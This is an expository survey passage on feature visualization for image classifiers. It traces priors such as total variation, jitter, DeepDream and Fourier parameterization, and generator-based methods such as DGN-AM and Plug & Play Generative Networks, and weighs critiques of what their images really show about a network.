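The exponent $\beta$ determines which artifacts remain. Consider one row of pixels in an image whose rows are all alike. If ten pixels alternate between 0 and 1, there are nine differences of 1 and the penalty is 9, so noise is heavily penalized. A single sharp edge from 0 to 1 has a penalty of 1. With $\beta = 1$, a gradual ramp of ten steps of 0.1 also has a penalty of 1, so sharp edges can remain. With $\beta = 2$, the ramp's penalty is only 10 × 0.01 = 0.1, and the search replaces edges with ramps.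 Mahendran and Vedaldi found that $\beta = 2$ gave washed-out images.

But $\beta = 1$ produced isolated spikes. A small dot has a short outline, so it adds little to the penalty, and if a network samples only some positions, a dot at each of them may be enough to activate it. Setting $\beta$ above 1 suppresses the spikes by penalizing steep changes more heavily, but it also makes the image less sharp.

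*Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2015) then applied the same kind of penalties to activation maximization. Total variation removes much of the noise, but it compares only adjacent pixels, so it can't ensure that an image shows one whole ostrich rather than five ostrich heads. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* found repeated fragments and unnatural colors in images made this way.

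The repetition comes from the objective. A step that raises the "ostrich" logit can strengthen an ostrich already in the picture or begin another one elsewhere, and the gradient combines both changes. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* proposes smoothing the image heavily at first, which tends to produce one blurry object in the middle, and then refining the center more than the edges. This "center-biased regularization" reduces the number of fragments but does not guarantee a single object. It also assumes that people usually center their subjects in photographs, so a centered ostrich is no longer evidence that the classifier is sensitive to position.

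### Decay, blur and clipping

A prior does not have to be a penalty with a gradient. Yosinski and colleagues alternated between a step of ascent and an operation $r$ that makes the image slightly more regular:

$$x \leftarrow r\!\left(x + \eta\,\frac{\partial a}{\partial x}\right)$$

They tested four such operations:

- **Decay** multiplies every pixel value by a number slightly below one. It is the L2 penalty in another form, because a gradient step on that penalty also shrinks every value by the same fraction. It prevents a few extreme pixels from dominating the image, but it shrinks fine and coarse patterns equally, so the noise remains. If the decay is too strong, the search fails.
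- **Gaussian blur** replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings, which removes fine detail. The researchers blurred only every few steps to save computation. Many light blurs add up to a heavy one. Without the steps of ascent in between, 100 blurs of width 0.5 would equal a single blur of width 5. Blurring also removes real edges, and the images look soft.
- **Clipping by norm** sets the weakest pixels to zero. After decay and blurring, every pixel still has some gradient, so areas that hardly matter to the unit fill up with faint patterns. Clipping leaves these areas blank.
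- **Clipping by contribution** instead sets to zero the pixels that affect the activation least. Measuring this exactly would require removing each pixel in turn and running the network again, or 51,529 runs for an image of 227 by 227 pixels. The researchers estimate it from one gradient, by multiplying each pixel's three color values by their gradients and taking the absolute value of the sum.

Both kinds of clipping remove a fixed percentage of the pixels. At 50 percent, half of the image becomes blank at that step, regardless of what the unit responds to. A blank background in the finished picture is therefore weak evidence that the unit ignores backgrounds.

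Yosinski and colleagues chose the settings by generating images with 300 random combinations and picking four by eye. For the "gorilla" class, one combination gave smooth shapes, another gave fine detail, and another gave a sparse outline of the important regions. The network and the unit were the same each time, so these differences came from the prior. The researchers recommend looking at all four images together and report that one can nearly always guess the class from such a set, but they did not test this on anyone. Because they selected the settings for recognizable results, the clarity of the images reveals less about the classifier than if they had fixed the settings in advance.

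### Jitter, multiple scales and DeepDream

In June 2015, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka published much more vivid images in *Inceptionism*, a Google blog post. They started from random noise and adjusted it to raise the network's score for "banana". They report that this does not work very well by itself, but does if the image must also have statistics like those of natural images, such as correlated neighboring pixels.

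Mahendran and Vedaldi credit the Google researchers with another prior, jitter, which shifts the image by a small random amount at each step. Some patterns excite a unit only when they line up exactly with the positions that the network samples. They lose their effect after a shift of a pixel or two, so a search over many shifts does not build them up. When Mahendran and Vedaldi maximized the "tree frog" class in AlexNet, jitter produced larger and crisper shapes. Jitter does not prevent repetition, because shifting an image with many frogs does not reduce their number. Its benefit also depends on which other priors are used. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* includes a comparison in which total variation alone looked as good as total variation with jitter.

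*Feature Visualization* also attributes multi-scale ascent to the Google work. This method optimizes a small version of the image first, then enlarges the result and continues. Each unit responds to a patch of fixed size in pixels, which covers much of a small image but only a small part of a large one. The early rounds therefore create large shapes, and the later rounds add detail. The later rounds can also fill a large shape with small copies of the same motif, because nothing in the objective requires the scales to fit together.

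The most famous images came from a different objective. Mordvintsev and colleagues took an ordinary photograph, chose a layer and amplified whatever that layer already detected. The usual form of this objective is the sum of the squared activations in the layer, which has the gradient

$$\nabla_x \sum_j a_j(x)^2 = 2\sum_j a_j(x)\,\nabla_x a_j(x)$$

Each update step weights a unit's gradient by its current activation. If a bird detector has an activation of 3 and a tower detector an activation of 1, the step favors the bird three to one, and the imbalance grows as the bird becomes clearer. So a cloud that looks slightly like a bird can turn into a detailed bird. Early layers add strokes and simple ornaments, and later layers add whole objects. The network was trained mostly on pictures of animals, so clouds turned into hybrids that the researchers named "Pig-Snail" and "Dog-Fish".

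Google released the code as DeepDream. It grew into a small art movement, according to the company's announcement of *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*. A DeepDream image is hard to interpret as an explanation because it depends on the starting photograph and mixes the responses of every unit in a layer. Mahendran and Vedaldi describe a more controlled version called caricaturization. It weights each unit by its activation on the original photograph and keeps those weights fixed, so the result exaggerates the features the network detected in that photograph instead of those introduced by the search.

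### Random transformations and a change of coordinates

By 2017, researchers had tried many variations. Some blurred the gradient instead of the image, and others used filters that smooth flat areas but preserve edges. *Feature Visualization*, by Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, organized these methods and added a recipe of its own. One part of it extends jitter to other transformations. At each of 2,560 steps, the procedure

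1. pads the image by 16 pixels,
2. shifts it by up to 16 pixels,
3. scales it by a random factor between 0.95 and 1.05,
4. rotates it by up to 5 degrees,
5. shifts it again by up to 8 pixels, and
6. crops the padding.

One method distorts the image slightly, for example by rotating it, before computing the gradient. The image must excite the unit under these distortions, which penalizes patterns that depend on exact alignment. Real objects usually remain recognizable after such changes, but the result can still contain fragments in impossible arrangements. The method would also make a unit that is sensitive to small rotations look less sensitive than it is.

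The other part changes the coordinates of the search. Any image is a sum of waves of different frequencies, and the Fourier transform gives the strength of each wave. The method searches over scaled wave strengths instead of pixels. If $c_k$ is the strength of wave $k$ in the image, the search variable is $z_k$, where $c_k = s_k z_k$. The scale $s_k$ is small for high frequencies, which are weak in photographs. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to $z_k$ is $s_k$ times the gradient with respect to $c_k$. A step of plain gradient ascent therefore changes the image's wave by

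$$\Delta c_k = s_k\,\Delta z_k = \eta\, s_k^2\,\frac{\partial a}{\partial c_k}$$

If a fine wave has a tenth of the scale of a coarse one, it grows a hundredth as fast for the same gradient. The researchers used Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each variable, which changes this ratio, but fine waves still grow more slowly. They treated color similarly. Red, green and blue tend to rise and fall together in photographs, so they measured these correlations in the training images and searched over three uncorrelated combinations of the colors.

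This change of coordinates doesn't exclude any image or move the maxima. It changes the direction of steepest ascent, and so which maximum the search approaches and how quickly. *Feature Visualization* leaves open whether it only speeds up the search or also acts as a prior. Ordinary ascent keeps improving as the number of steps grows exponentially, which suggests that it may just be slow. But the change of coordinates reduces high-frequency noise even when every other prior is off, which suggests that it acts as a prior. In practice it probably does, because researchers stop after a fixed number of steps, when slow-growing patterns have had less chance to form. A later method goes further and fixes the strength of every frequency.

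The people who made these images judged them the clearest yet made without a learned model of photographs, and controlled tests with other viewers came later. *Feature Visualization* acknowledges that fair comparisons are difficult because each method has so many settings.

### Units with several facets

These priors are all meant to make one image look natural, but they don't account for the fact that a class may include things that look nothing alike. ImageNet's "grocery store" photographs include rows of produce, cashiers and storefronts seen from a parking lot. Unless the search is limited to one of these facets, different parts of the image may develop toward different ones.

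*Multifaceted Feature Visualization* addresses this by changing the starting image:

1. Run all of the roughly 1,300 training photographs of a class through the network and record the 4,096 activations of a late layer for each.
2. Compress these activations to 50 numbers and then to a position on a two-dimensional map, where similar photographs lie close together.
3. Divide the map into ten clusters.
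4. Average the 15 photographs nearest the center of each cluster.
5. Start activation maximization from each of the ten average images.

For an internal unit, the method starts with the 1,000 images that activate it most, out of a set of 50,000. For "bell pepper", the ten runs produced red, yellow and green peppers, alone and in groups. For "movie theater", one run produced rows of seats and another a facade at night. Colors were more natural than in earlier work. Some results had a higher probability for a class other than the target. The network's top labels for two "grocery store" images were "custard apple" and "fig", as they might be for a real photograph of a fruit display.

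The average images bring information from photographs into the result, which makes it harder to know what the classifier contributed. They may supply only a layout of colors, or they may contain faint traces of the 15 originals that the search then sharpens. The search often produced an object of a different size from the outlines in the average image, which is some evidence against the second possibility. In one case, it started from a photograph of a stuffed pepper and produced a whole one, perhaps because the "pepper" unit gives little weight to stuffing. But the starting images would explain the natural background colors, so a blue sea behind a fishing reel is not good evidence that the unit responds to blue water.

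Some internal units seemed to combine several subjects. One produced an image that looked like both a turtle and a scuba diver, and its top dataset examples also included whales and sharks. The unit may detect things under water, or the clustering may have failed to separate its facets. The researchers tried two attribution methods but could not tell which explanation was right.

*Feature Visualization* needs no photographs at this stage. It optimizes several images at once, with the added term mentioned earlier that pushes them apart. To compare images, it uses the Gram matrix of a layer, which records how strongly each pair of channels is active at the same positions:

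$$G_{ij} = \sum_{u,v} a_i(u,v)\,a_j(u,v)$$

Here $a_i(u,v)$ is the activation of channel $i$ at position $(u,v)$. The diversity term is the negative sum of the cosine similarities between the Gram matrices of all pairs of images:

$$C = -\sum_a\sum_{b\neq a}\frac{\operatorname{vec}(G_a)\cdot\operatorname{vec}(G_b)}{\lVert\operatorname{vec}(G_a)\rVert\,\lVert\operatorname{vec}(G_b)\rVert}$$

where $\operatorname{vec}$ writes a matrix as one long vector. Summing over positions discards where each pattern occurs. Moving the same ball from one corner to another barely changes the Gram matrix, so the search earns almost nothing by doing it. Changing the ball's texture does earn a reward.

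With this diversity term, one unit in GoogLeNet produced several types of ball, and another produced cats, foxes and cars. The second result suggests that a neuron need not correspond to a single concept. However, the term can add features unrelated to the unit, such as stray eyes, or vary the images in unnatural ways, so that soccer balls and golf balls do not separate cleanly. Clustering photographs separates such types more naturally, but it can find only facets present in the collection.

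### What the images revealed about classifiers

Researchers in these years debated whether classifiers learn the overall structure of objects or only local cues. Nguyen and colleagues took the repeated motifs in their fooling images as evidence for local cues. If a network had learned what a whole fox looks like, they argued, extra pairs of ears should lower its confidence. By this reasoning, a network might recognize jaguars by their spots, regardless of how many legs they have.

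Yosinski and colleagues came to doubt this view. Their images of beetles had coherent structure across more than 100 pixels, even though their priors acted only on single pixels or small neighborhoods, so the structure must have come mainly from the network. They suggested that earlier priors had been too weak to reveal it. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* reaches the same conclusion, but its images are weaker evidence because their starting points already contained the rough layout of real photographs.

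These findings are compatible. The fooling images show that a classifier can be highly confident about an image that contains no whole object. The images made with stronger priors show that whole objects also raise the score, and that a search will find some of this structure once the priors exclude patterns that are easier to find. Neither result establishes how much the network uses overall structure when it classifies an ordinary photograph.

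Synthetic images sometimes pointed to responses that dataset examples did not show. Yosinski and colleagues built a tool that displays a network's activations live as it processes webcam video. The nine dataset images that most strongly activated one channel in the fifth layer all showed dog faces. On the webcam, the channel also responded to flowers printed on a blanket. Its synthetic images had partly shown this response, but the nine photographs contained no flowers. This evidence is stronger than that for most published synthetic images, because a real input confirmed what the synthetic images suggested.

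The best-known discovery is in *Inceptionism*, where Mordvintsev and colleagues generated images for "dumbbell" and found arms attached to the weights. They concluded that the network had not fully separated the dumbbell from the person lifting it, and suggested that its training images may never have shown a dumbbell without an arm holding it.

The prior here required only natural statistics such as correlations between neighboring pixels, which cannot produce an arm. The arms must have come from the network, and they presumably raised the "dumbbell" score. An advantage of weak, handwritten priors is that they allow this inference. A model trained on photographs could have added the arms simply because arms often appear beside dumbbells in its training data.

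But the images do not show that the classifier needs an arm to recognize a dumbbell. A search for the highest score adds any feature that raises the score, even slightly, so an arm can appear even if the dumbbell alone would have been enough. The images also do not show how common bare dumbbells were in the training set. Mordvintsev and colleagues only guessed at the cause, and they published four images from one network without saying how they had chosen them. One could test the guess by counting the training photographs that include an arm and comparing the classifier's accuracy on dumbbells with and without someone holding them, but the blog post reports neither check.

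## Generator networks as the image prior, 2016 to 2017

A penalty on differences between neighboring pixels can suppress noise, but it contains no information about what a dog or a volcano looks like. In 2016, researchers began to use a generator instead, a neural network that has learned from photographs to turn a short list of numbers, the latent code, into an image. They searched over codes rather than pixels. If $G(h)$ is the image that the generator makes from the code $h$, and $a(x)$ is a unit's activation when the classifier receives the image $x$, the problem becomes

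$$h^* = \arg\max_h\; a(G(h))$$

and the explanation is the image $G(h^*)$. The weights of both networks stay fixed.

By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the code is

$$\nabla_h\, a(G(h)) = J^\top\, \nabla_x a$$

where $J$ is the matrix of derivatives $\partial x_i/\partial h_j$, the rate at which each pixel changes with each number in the code. A small step of size $\eta$ along this gradient changes the image by about $\eta\, J J^\top \nabla_x a$, so the image can change only in ways that the generator can produce.

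Suppose an image has four pixels in a row and the code has two numbers, one for the brightness of the left pair and one for the right pair. Let the classifier's gradient be (3, −1, 2, −2). Ascent over pixels would add $\eta$ times this alternating pattern of light and dark. Ascent over codes sums the gradient within each pair, which gives 2 for the left and 0 for the right, so the image changes by $\eta$ × (2, 2, 0, 0), which no longer alternates. But the second pixel gets brighter even though this lowers the activation, because this generator cannot brighten the first pixel alone.

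### Generative adversarial networks

The generators of this period owe much of their realism to generative adversarial networks (GANs), which Ian Goodfellow and others proposed in 2014. A GAN consists of two networks with opposing goals. The generator makes images. The discriminator receives both generated images and real photographs, and outputs $D(x)$, its estimate of the probability that the image $x$ is a photograph. For photographs $x_i$ and codes $h_i$, the two networks minimize

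$$L_D = -\sum_i \Big[\log D(x_i) + \log\big(1-D(G(h_i))\big)\Big], \qquad L_{\text{adv}} = -\sum_i \log D(G(h_i))$$

Training adjusts the discriminator's weights to reduce $L_D$ and the generator's weights to reduce $L_{\text{adv}}$. For example, if the discriminator gives a photograph a 0.9 probability of being real and a generated image 0.2, its loss is −ln 0.9 − ln 0.8 = 0.33, and the generator's loss is −ln 0.2 = 1.61. If the generator improves until its image gets 0.5, its loss falls to 0.69 and the discriminator's rises to 0.80. The discriminator must then detect subtler differences between generated images and photographs.

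An ideal discriminator would output $p_{\text{data}}(x)/(p_{\text{data}}(x)+p_{\text{model}}(x))$, where $p_{\text{data}}$ describes how common an image is among photographs and $p_{\text{model}}$ how common it is among generated images. An image four times as common among photographs as among generated images would get 0.8. If the two distributions matched, every image would get 0.5. In practice, training often oscillates or diverges, and the generator may learn to make only some kinds of images in the data.

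### A generator that inverts a classifier

The generator in a standard GAN turns random codes into images. Dosovitskiy and Brox (2016), in *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks*, instead trained generators to reconstruct a photograph from the activations it produced inside the classifier AlexNet. The most relevant layer here is AlexNet's first fully connected layer, fc6, which has 4,096 units. If $E(x)$ denotes the fc6 activations for a photograph $x$, the generator learns to make $G(E(x))$ resemble $x$.

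For each photograph $x$ with code $h = E(x)$, the loss has three terms:

$$L = \lambda_{\text{img}}\lVert G(h)-x\rVert^2 + \lambda_{\text{feat}}\lVert C(G(h))-C(x)\rVert^2 - \lambda_{\text{adv}}\log D(G(h))$$

The first loss compares the two images pixel by pixel. The second compares their features in a fixed network $C$, usually AlexNet up to its fifth layer. The third is the adversarial loss.

Pixel error alone is a poor guide to whether two images look alike. Dosovitskiy and Brox give the example of black and white zebra stripes. If the pattern shifts by one stripe, every pixel is wrong by the full range, whereas a plain gray image is wrong by only half of it. A generator trained only on pixel error will therefore output gray when its input does not specify exactly where the stripes are. The fc6 code leaves many such details uncertain, so the generator averages over the possibilities and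 produces a blur.

Dosovitskiy and Brox tested the method with some of the loss terms removed. Pixel error plus the adversarial loss gave sharp images, but they showed different objects from the original photographs. Without the adversarial loss, the images were very noisy. Without pixel error, the method still worked well, but training was less stable and artifacts appeared at the borders.

They also measured errors on a scale where 100 percent is the average distance between two different test images. For fc6, training with the full loss gave an error of 55 percent in pixels and 48 percent in features, while training on pixel error alone gave 46 percent in pixels and 79 percent in features. So the sharper reconstruction matches the photograph's pixels less closely. When the code doesn't specify a detail, the adversarial loss rewards the generator for inventing a plausible one.

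### Searching the codes

Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks via deep generator networks*, applied these generators to activation maximization. They named the method DGN-AM, for deep generator network activation maximization. Its objective is

$$h^* = \arg\max_h\; a(G(h)) - \lambda\lVert h\rVert$$

with $\lambda = 0.005$. For a class such as "candle", $a$ is the logit. The procedure is:

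1. Start from a random code of 4,096 numbers.
2. Run the code through the generator to get an image of 227 by 227 pixels.
3. Run the image through the classifier to get the unit's activation.
4. Backpropagate from the unit through the classifier to the pixels, and on through the generator to the code.
5. Change the code along the gradient of the objective, and clip each number to its permitted range.
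6. Repeat from step 2.

The image has 154,587 numbers, about 38 times as many as the code. Each number in the code also affects many pixels, so one step can change the shape of a whole object.

The search clips each number in the code to between 0 and $3\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of that number over the codes of real photographs. The lower limit is 0 because fc6 replaces negative values with zero. The generator was trained only on codes from real photographs, so its training did not determine what it should draw for a very different code. Clipping is a crude way to keep the search close to the training codes, but Nguyen and colleagues report that it improved the images substantially.

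The results also depended on which layer the codes came from. Codes from the fully connected layers fc6 and fc7 gave coherent objects, with fc6 working best, while codes from the third and fifth layers, which are convolutional, gave images full of repeated fragments. Each number in a convolutional code affects only a small region, so the search can add a piece of a robin in one place regardless of how many robins are elsewhere. A number in a fully connected code draws on the whole image and can help represent how many objects there are and where. Convolutional codes are also much longer, which may make the search harder.

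The results would have looked close to photographs to many viewers. A table lamp, for example, had a base and a shade and stood in the middle of the picture. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that even a classifier's output units carry a great deal of information about the overall structure of objects, contrary to the earlier suggestion that classifiers learn only local cues. They also checked whether the generator was reproducing training photographs. They compared each image in a sample of synthetic images with the nearest training photograph of the same class, both in pixels and in each of the classifier's eight layers, and found no sign of copying.

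As in earlier work, the researchers chose the step size, the number of steps and the penalty by trying many random combinations and keeping those that gave the best pictures. They found no correlation between a unit's activation and how recognizable its image was, so they could not have used activation to identify the clearest pictures. The published pictures are clear partly because the researchers selected the settings this way.

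### Other classifiers and other training sets

Training a generator took Dosovitskiy and Brox between 500,000 and a million steps, so using one generator for many classifiers would save training. Nguyen and colleagues tested this with a generator trained only on ImageNet photographs to invert CaffeNet, a minor variant of AlexNet. It worked well for an AlexNet trained to recognize 205 kinds of place from 2.5 million photographs in the MIT Places collection. The images for a network that classifies human activities in video frames were recognizable but less sharp. That network was a heavily modified CaffeNet, and its training images looked quite different from ImageNet's. Either difference could explain the lower quality.

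The generator also did less well on two other ImageNet classifiers, the 22-layer GoogLeNet and a 50-layer ResNet. The images got worse as the classifier's design moved further from CaffeNet's, though this may instead be because gradients deteriorate as they pass through a deeper network. In either case, picture quality is a poor measure of what a network has learned. ResNet produced worse pictures than GoogLeNet, even though it had the right label among its top five predictions 93.3 percent of the time, compared with 88.9 percent for GoogLeNet.

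Among networks of the same design, image quality increased with accuracy to some extent. Images from a CaffeNet became clearer over its first 200,000 training steps. Its "swimming trunks" unit at first produced people against a blue ocean, and produced the garment itself only after about 300,000 steps. Two other CaffeNets, which had memorized small subsets of ImageNet, produced recognizable but worse images. They classified only 20.2 and 31.5 percent of new photographs correctly, compared with 57.4 percent for the fully trained network. All the images were made with the same generator, so the differences must have come from the classifiers.

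DGN-AM also works on internal units. For CaffeNet, its images mostly agreed with those from multifaceted feature visualization and had more realistic colors and textures, but human and animal faces came out badly. In the network for places, the images for a unit that other researchers had labeled a television screen detector also showed people on television.

Nguyen and colleagues also searched for images that activate two units at once. Maximizing the sum of the two activations often failed because the search increased only the easier one, so they subtracted a penalty proportional to the difference between the activations. Combining "prison" and "candles" produced an image of the outside of a prison at night. Searching on pairs can reveal responses that a search on one unit misses.

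### Maximization as sampling

Like earlier activation maximization methods, DGN-AM produced images with little variety. For "cardoon", a thistle-like plant, nearly every run gave a close-up of one plant on a green background. The nine photographs that most strongly activated the unit looked much the same, but a random selection of cardoon photographs was far more varied. *Plug & Play Generative Networks* (Nguyen, Clune and colleagues, 2016) addressed this by treating the search as random sampling from a probability distribution instead of looking for a single best image.

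They start from the joint probability of an image $x$ and a label $y$, $p(x,y) = p(x)\,p(y\mid x)$. The first factor is how natural the image is, and the second is the classifier's probability for the label. Once the label is fixed to a class $c$, the distribution to sample from is

$$p(x\mid y=c) \propto p(x)\,p(y=c\mid x)$$

"Plug & Play Generative Networks" takes the two factors from separate networks, whereas a single network supplied both in the clamped belief networks of 2009. An investigator can therefore replace one network and keep the other, which is what "plug and play" in the title refers to.

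To draw the samples, Nguyen and colleagues adapt the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm. At each step, this algorithm moves $x$ along the gradient of the log-probability and adds random noise:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \tfrac{\sigma^2}{2}\nabla_x\log p(x_t) + N(0,\sigma^2)$$

Here $N(0,\sigma^2)$ is Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The gradient leads toward probable images, and the noise keeps the process from settling on the most probable one. The full algorithm then accepts or rejects each step so that the samples follow the distribution exactly. This test requires the ratio of two probabilities, which is usually unavailable for images, so Nguyen and colleagues leave it out. They also give each term its own multiplier:

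$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon_1\nabla_x\log p(x_t) + \epsilon_2\nabla_x\log p(y=c\mid x_t) + N(0,\epsilon_3^2)$$

The $\epsilon_1$ term makes the image more natural, whatever its class. The $\epsilon_2$ term makes it more typical of class $c$ according to the classifier. The $\epsilon_3$ term adds variety.

Earlier methods correspond to particular choices of these terms. Plain gradient ascent sets $(\epsilon_1,\epsilon_2,\epsilon_3) = (0,1,0)$, which omits the prior term. This amounts to assuming that $p(x)$ is the same for every image. Colored noise is then as plausible as a photograph, so it is unsurprising that the search returns noise.

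An L2 penalty corresponds to a Gaussian $p(x)$ centered on the average image. Measured from that average, the gradient of $\log p(x)$ is proportional to $-x$, and the update becomes

$$x_{t+1} = (1-\lambda)\,x_t + \nabla_x\log p(y=c\mid x_t)$$

which is the decay that Yosinski and colleagues had used. Under this prior, the most natural image of all is the blank average, and any two images with the same norm are equally natural, even if one is a photograph and the other is noise. Total variation corresponds to a $p(x)$ that falls as neighboring pixels differ more. Blur and jitter have no simple formula for $p(x)$, but they serve the same purpose as an operation applied to the image at each step. None of these methods adds noise in the sense of the $\epsilon_3$ term, so their only source of variety is the starting image.

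The match is not exact, because many earlier methods maximized the logit, whereas the framework uses the gradient of the log-probability. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that maximizing the plain softmax probability had produced poor images because its gradient vanishes when the probability is near zero, and that taking the logarithm corrects this.

### A learned prior and the variants compared

The update requires the gradient of $\log p(x)$, and no one has a formula for the probability of a natural image. But a denoising autoencoder, a network trained to remove Gaussian noise from its input, can approximate this gradient. If $R(x)$ is its output for the input $x$ and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise in training, then for small $\sigma$

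$$\nabla_x\log p(x)\approx\frac{R(x)-x}{\sigma^2}$$

The network corrects an image in the direction that makes it more probable. For example, suppose the data are single numbers drawn from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The gradient of the log density at $x=2$ is −2. With noise of variance 0.01, the best possible denoiser returns 2/1.01 ≈ 1.9802. Dividing its correction by the noise variance gives (1.9802 − 2)/0.01 = −1.98, which is close to the true gradient.

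Nguyen and colleagues compared DGN-AM with four new versions of their method on image quality and on how quickly a run moves from one picture of the class to another. All but the first of the new versions search the fc6 codes, which requires a prior over codes, $p(h)$, instead of one over images.

| Version | Searches over | Source of the prior term | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPGN-$x$ | Pixels | Denoising autoencoder for images | Images grow blurry and change little in hundreds of steps |
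| DGN-AM | Codes | A simple Gaussian, with no learning | Better images, but a run stays on nearly the same one |
| PPGN-$h$ | Codes | Seven-layer denoising autoencoder for codes | Similar to DGN-AM |
| Joint PPGN-$h$ | Codes | Generator followed by encoder, trained with noise | Better images, and the fastest change between pictures |
| Noiseless Joint PPGN-$h$ | Codes | Generator followed by encoder, trained without noise | The best images, with slightly slower change |

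The joint versions get their prior from networks that the method already includes. The generator turns a code $h$ into an image, and the encoder turns the image back into a code, $E(G(h))$. The prior term moves $h$ toward this new code:

$$h_{t+1} = h_t + \epsilon_1\big(E(G(h_t))-h_t\big) + \epsilon_2\nabla_h\log p(y=c\mid G(h_t)) + N(0,\epsilon_3^2)$$

Turning the code into an image and encoding it again helps because the generator tends to produce a realistic image even from an odd code, and the encoder then returns a code that fits a realistic image. The separate autoencoder in PPGN-$h$ has to learn which codes are plausible without going through an image, and seems to have learned this poorly.

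The best version uses $\epsilon_1 = 10^{-5}$, $\epsilon_2 = 1$ and $\epsilon_3 = 10^{-17}$. Under the original Langevin rule, a step multiplier of 1 would require noise with a standard deviation of 1.4, so this version is gradient ascent with a learned prior and almost no noise. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that proper sampling requires noise, but they found that a tiny amount gave better and more varied images. The probabilistic account motivates the method and relates it to earlier ones, but it doesn't guarantee that images appear in the proportions implied by $p(x)\,p(y\mid x)$.

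The images are nonetheless much more varied. The researchers ran the method ten times for "volcano", with 200 steps per run, and discarded images with a class probability below 0.97. The remaining images included dormant and erupting volcanoes, with one peak or two, above forests or glaciers, by day and by night. For an internal unit already known to detect faces, the method produced human faces, dog faces and houses with windows like eye sockets. The learned prior seems responsible for the added variety, since runs of the best version got stuck on one picture when it was removed.

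Nguyen and colleagues show the improvement over DGN-AM in pictures but do not measure it. In their comparison with photographs, Google's Inception classifier gave the intended label to 59.6 percent of the synthetic images and 76.1 percent of the photographs. The synthetic images were still less varied than the photographs, scoring 0.23 against 0.10 on a measure of similarity between images of the same class.

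Varying $\epsilon_1$ changes the balance between the prior and the classifier. When the researchers set it to zero for the class "planetarium", the run stayed on one picture. With a small value, the run moved from one planetarium to another. A large value overrode the classifier's gradient, and the run moved through generic images of no particular class. The researchers chose the value that gave the best quality and diversity for many classes. This is a sensible way to generate images, but it does not establish that the balance is right for explaining a classifier.

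### Whether the generator explains the picture

A realistic generator may add details that the classifier does not respond to. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that if a synthetic lawn mower stands on grass, we can be more confident that the "lawn mower" unit has learned to respond to grass. This inference would be reasonable with a weak prior, but the generator was trained on many ImageNet photographs of mowers on grass. It might have learned to produce the two together, as the generator in the four-pixel example could only brighten two pixels together.

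The probabilistic framework makes the problem explicit. Suppose that under $p(x)$, 80 percent of plausible images of dumbbells include an arm, and that the classifier gives "dumbbell" a probability of 0.6 when there is an arm and 0.9 when there is none. The share of samples with an arm is

$$\frac{0.8\times0.6}{0.8\times0.6+0.2\times0.9} = 0.73$$

Nearly three quarters of the pictures would show an arm, although this classifier gives higher scores to dumbbells without one. If arms had no effect on the score, the share would be 80 percent, as in the prior.

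Nguyen and colleagues tested whether images made with a generator can still reveal a classifier unit's preference for unnatural images. They trained three new classifiers, each with 2,000 classes, half containing ordinary ImageNet photographs and half containing altered copies. They made the copies by randomly rearranging the quarters of each photograph for one classifier, swapping the color channels for another, and blurring the photographs for the third. They then ran DGN-AM with the original generator, which had learned only from ordinary photographs. The images for ordinary classes often showed coherent objects with natural colors, while those for altered classes showed cut-up objects, false colors or washed-out detail.

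The generator can therefore produce unnatural images when they strongly activate a classifier, and at least these broad properties came from the classifier. In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues propose using archetypes to find software errors. If an error swapped the color channels before images reached a network, the network's accuracy might look normal, but its archetypes would have the wrong colors.

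However, the design of the test made the alterations unusually important for classification. Each classifier had to distinguish ordinary photographs of a brambling, a small bird, from altered photographs of the same species. The alteration was the only systematic difference between them, so training strongly favored responding to it. An ordinary classifier's output may not depend on the background behind a brambling or the number of legs on a dog, and a generator has the most freedom over such details. The researchers also judged the results by eye.

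For dog classes, DGN-AM often produced patches of fur instead of a whole animal, which could have been a fault of the generator. Nguyen and colleagues took five classes with similar problems, including Irish terriers and school buses, and moved the photographs with a standard view, such as a dog standing on its feet, into separate classes. After they retrained the classifier, units for the new classes produced standing terriers and entire buses. Only 2 to 18 percent of photographs in the original classes had shown such a view, compared with 49 percent for bramblings, which the method had drawn well from the start. The incomplete images therefore probably reflected what the classifier had learned rather than a fault of the generator.

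However, Nguyen and colleagues found that the generator still produced realistic images after they added random noise to the codes of real photographs, even when the noise reached 20 percent of the average activation. They consider this an advantage because the generator can turn an unrealistic code back into a realistic picture, but it could also hide evidence of a fault from someone checking the classifier.

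Findings from synthetic images and videos are most convincing where researchers confirmed them on real inputs, without relying on the generator. In the survey, Nguyen and colleagues describe a search for images that would make a captioning network output "A bird is sitting on a branch". The images showed branches but no birds. The researchers then erased the bird from a photograph of a bird on a branch, and the network's caption still mentioned a bird. Similarly, synthetic videos for an activity classifier consisted of unrelated frames, and shuffling the frames of real videos made little difference to the classifier's decisions.

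The survey nevertheless concedes that a powerful prior carries a higher risk of misleading images, because a feature may come from the prior, the network or both. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) raises the same objection, calling it a key drawback of generative priors that one can't tell which parts of the image come from the network under study and which from the generative model.

Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, likewise object that generator-based counterfactual methods explain one black box with another. A counterfactual is an altered version of a given image that receives a different label, such as a brain scan changed just enough for a classifier to report a tumor. A realistic counterfactual may reflect the classifier's decision boundary, the generator's image prior or an artifact of the optimization.

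Kelly and colleagues also report a possible case of it. They ran a GAN-based method on brain scans and photographs of skin lesions that two classifiers had labeled as healthy. The counterfactuals resembled one another much more than the original images did, which suggests that the GAN had learned to turn every image into nearly the same one. Shortcuts in the classifiers may have made this worse, and they could not fully separate the two causes, which is the difficulty they describe.

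One can reply that every method needs some prior, since a search without one returns noise. The critics' alternatives also use outside information. Görgün and colleagues match the activations of their image to those of real reference photographs, and they add total variation and L2 penalties. Kelly and colleagues start from a real scan and shift a patch of it toward pixel values from a similar scan that the classifier labels as diseased. They acknowledge that the result depends on how varied their reference scans are. Staying close to the starting scan also constrains the result much as a prior would, but an archetype has no original image that could constrain it in this way.

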